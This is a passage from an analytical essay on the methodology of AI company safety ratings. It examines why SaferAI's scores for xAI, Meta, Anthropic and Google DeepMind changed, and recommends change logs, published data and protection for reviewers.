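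Semafor's description is wrong because both the evidence and the criteria had changed. It also can't be right about previous frameworks in xAI's case, since SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, told Chow in 2024 that xAI had published barely anything about risk management.

That makes xAI's rise the best supported of these changes. A company with almost no documents would have scored close to zero under either set of rules, so its first score hardly needs restating. The 18 points reflect a real increase in what xAI had written down, but they don't show that its conduct improved to match. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results.

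Meta probably improved too. It published its first framework in February 2025, between the two rounds. Narrowing the evidence could only have lowered Meta's rating, so it doesn't explain the rise. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the new criteria may have suited Meta better than the old ones, particularly as its framework does well on modelling how risks could lead to harm.

The claim that Anthropic got worse is weaker. According to TIME, Campos blamed its lower score partly on Anthropic removing commitments on insider threats from its safety policy just before it released its Claude 4 models. If all 65 criteria counted equally, each would be worth about 1.5 points, and Anthropic would have had to drop from full marks to zero on about six of them to lose 9 points. The policy change therefore can't explain most of the fall unless it affected several criteria or a heavily weighted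 one.

The narrower evidence plausibly caused much of the rest. For example, Anthropic described open-ended searches for unknown risks in a 2022 research paper. SaferAI could have credited Anthropic for that in 2024, but SaferAI now looks for a commitment in the framework, and no company scores above 10 per cent on this criterion.

Google DeepMind's fall probably has the same explanation. Meta's lead is only 2 points, though Semafor reported that Meta had "leapfrogged" the company. With equal weights, the lead would have disappeared if SaferAI had scored Meta at 25 instead of 50 per cent on five criteria. Stelling and colleagues write that their ranking differs from others because they look only at explicit commitments. They cite AI Lab Watch, another rating, which gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5.

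Even taken at face value, the scores contradict MLex's general claim, because two of the companies rose and two fell. The second round also left out Mistral, which SaferAI had called "very weak" in 2024 and had not published a framework. An average that covers only companies with frameworks will tend to make the industry look better than it is.

Stelling and colleagues write that they keep their methodology fixed over time. This can be true only from July 2025, but it already makes small changes easier to interpret. xAI's score fell from 18 to 16 per cent, and the final version of its framework, released in August 2025, dropped capability thresholds that were in the draft. The lower score is consistent with that change, although a 2-point difference could also come from rescoring.

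SaferAI updated its online ratings again in July 2026. Before adding that update to the series, an analyst should check that SaferAI used the same 65 criteria and weights, and note which version of each framework SaferAI assessed. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which had reached version 3.3 by the end of May 2026.

### Change logs for companies and raters

SaferAI's own work shows why framework versions matter. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification when they revised their frameworks. They add that outsiders can't easily tell whether a change is a reasonable adaptation or a retreat from a commitment unless the company publishes a change log with its reasons.

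Anthropic partly meets this standard. The page where Anthropic (2023) publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy lists eight dated versions and describes what changed. It links to a redline, a copy with the changes marked, for four of the seven revisions. The list has no redline for either of the two big rewrites, versions 2.0 and 3.0. This is understandable, since nearly all the text would be marked, but these are the revisions where readers most need a table that matches old commitments to new ones.

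A rater needs to keep the same kind of log for its own scheme. Each entry should give the old and new wording, the reason for the change, the date of the decision and the expected effect on scores. For the lobbying indicator that the Future of Life Institute moved in winter 2025, an entry might read: "We moved this indicator from Governance to Information Sharing and reworded it to cover policy engagement in general. This is likely to raise Governance scores for companies that reviewers criticised for lobbying."

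### What to archive and publish

| Item | What it makes possible | How to release it |
|---|---|---|
| Score for every indicator and company | Comparing matched indicators, trying other weights | Public data file |
| Dated copies of the evidence | Re-scoring, and checking whether a policy or only a web page changed | Public list of sources, with copies available to researchers |
| Each reviewer's grades, before and after discussion | Estimating noise, severity and drift | Under pseudonyms or as summary figures |
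| Code or spreadsheet, including the prompts and versions of any AI judge | Checking the calculation | Public |
| Change log | Finding every revision without comparing two reports | Public, before the new scores |
| One edition scored under both schemes | Estimating the scheme effect for each company | Public, with both scores |

Even careful raters benefit from publishing their calculations. Stelling and colleagues calculate the score a company would get if it matched the best result any company achieved on each criterion. They report 54 per cent in the abstract and 51 per cent in the results. The difference comes from one of the four dimensions, risk analysis and evaluation, which is given as 39 per cent in one passage and 28 per cent in another. Averaging the four dimensions gives 54 per cent with the first figure and 51 per cent with the second.

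The 28 per cent is also OpenAI's score on that dimension, the highest of any company. Someone may have entered that score by mistake instead of combining the best results on each criterion, in which case 54 is correct. A reader with the code could check this quickly.

A spreadsheet also lets readers who disagree with a score check how much it affects the total. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored companies on 42 safety policies and published a spreadsheet in which readers can enter different scores and see how the totals change.

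The overlap edition is the most expensive item in the table and the most useful. The rater should score it when introducing the new scheme, because reviewers forget how they applied the old one. The rater should also report the scheme effect separately for different kinds of company. Mistral told Axios that the Future of Life Institute's approach penalises open-weight developers. An overlap edition would show whether a revision had lowered open-weight developers' scores more than others', though it couldn't show whether the approach is fair.

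If scoring everything twice is too much work, the rater can do it for a random sample of the changed indicators, or at least save the evidence so that someone can re-score it later.

### Protecting reviewers

This checklist may conflict with reviewers' need for confidentiality. An academic who gives a company an F may later want its funding, its data or a job there for a student. If companies could see who gave which grade, some experts would refuse to take part and others might be more lenient.

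On a small panel, pseudonyms protect reviewers less than they seem to. The Future of Life Institute names its reviewers in each edition, and Robert Trager was the only newcomer in 2026. If the institute published each reviewer's grades under the same pseudonym in every edition, the only new pseudonym in 2026 would be his. Changing the pseudonyms each edition would prevent this, but outsiders could then no longer follow any reviewer over time.

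Published averages can also reveal an individual reviewer's grade. In an invented example, seven reviewers give a company an average of 2.1 in one domain, and the six returning reviewers among them give it an average of 2.2. The new reviewer's grade must then be 7 × 2.1 − 6 × 2.2, or 1.5. A rater should therefore not publish the returning reviewers' average for each company. Publishing only the change in their average avoids this.

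A rater can go further by giving the full set of grades to an outside statistician who signs a confidentiality agreement. The statistician would publish the spread of grades in each domain, the effect of turnover and the estimated drift, which is nearly everything readers need to judge a trend. Reviewers could also agree when they join that the rater will release their grades after, say, five years. By then a reviewer is less likely to lose a grant over a grade, though the grade could still embarrass a reviewer who has since joined the company they graded.

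SaferAI avoids the problem by using its own researchers, who have less to fear from a company than outside academics do. They sign the paper and publish the reasoning behind all 780 scores. But this narrows the range of views, and Stelling and colleagues also discussed their scores until little disagreement remained. Unless SaferAI kept the scores from before those discussions, nobody can now estimate how much its researchers initially disagreed.

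### Wording for three situations

Two editions are comparable if the scheme stayed the same, or if an overlap edition shows that the changes had less effect than noise. The rater should state the basis for the comparison and the size of the noise. For an invented company:

> Company A's score rose from 52 to 58. Both editions used the same indicators, evidence rules and reviewers. Chance alone could move a score by about 3 points either way, so the company has probably improved on the practices that this rating covers.

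If only part of the scheme stayed the same, the comparable part should come first and the overall scores second. For the 2025 transparency index, Stanford CRFM could have written:

> On questions that stayed similar, companies disclosed less than in 2024 about the computing resources behind their models. The overall average was 41, compared with 58 in 2024, but these averages do not show a trend because we changed 91 of the 100 indicators, five companies left and four joined. Among the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer), the average fell from 56 to 54.

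If the editions are not comparable, the rater should say so next to the new score and report specific changes in conduct instead. For SaferAI's rating of Anthropic in July 2025:

> Anthropic scores 35 per cent. This score cannot be compared with the 2.2 out of 5 it received in October 2024, because SaferAI has changed its criteria and now counts only safety frameworks. Since the last edition, Anthropic has removed commitments on insider threats from its policy.
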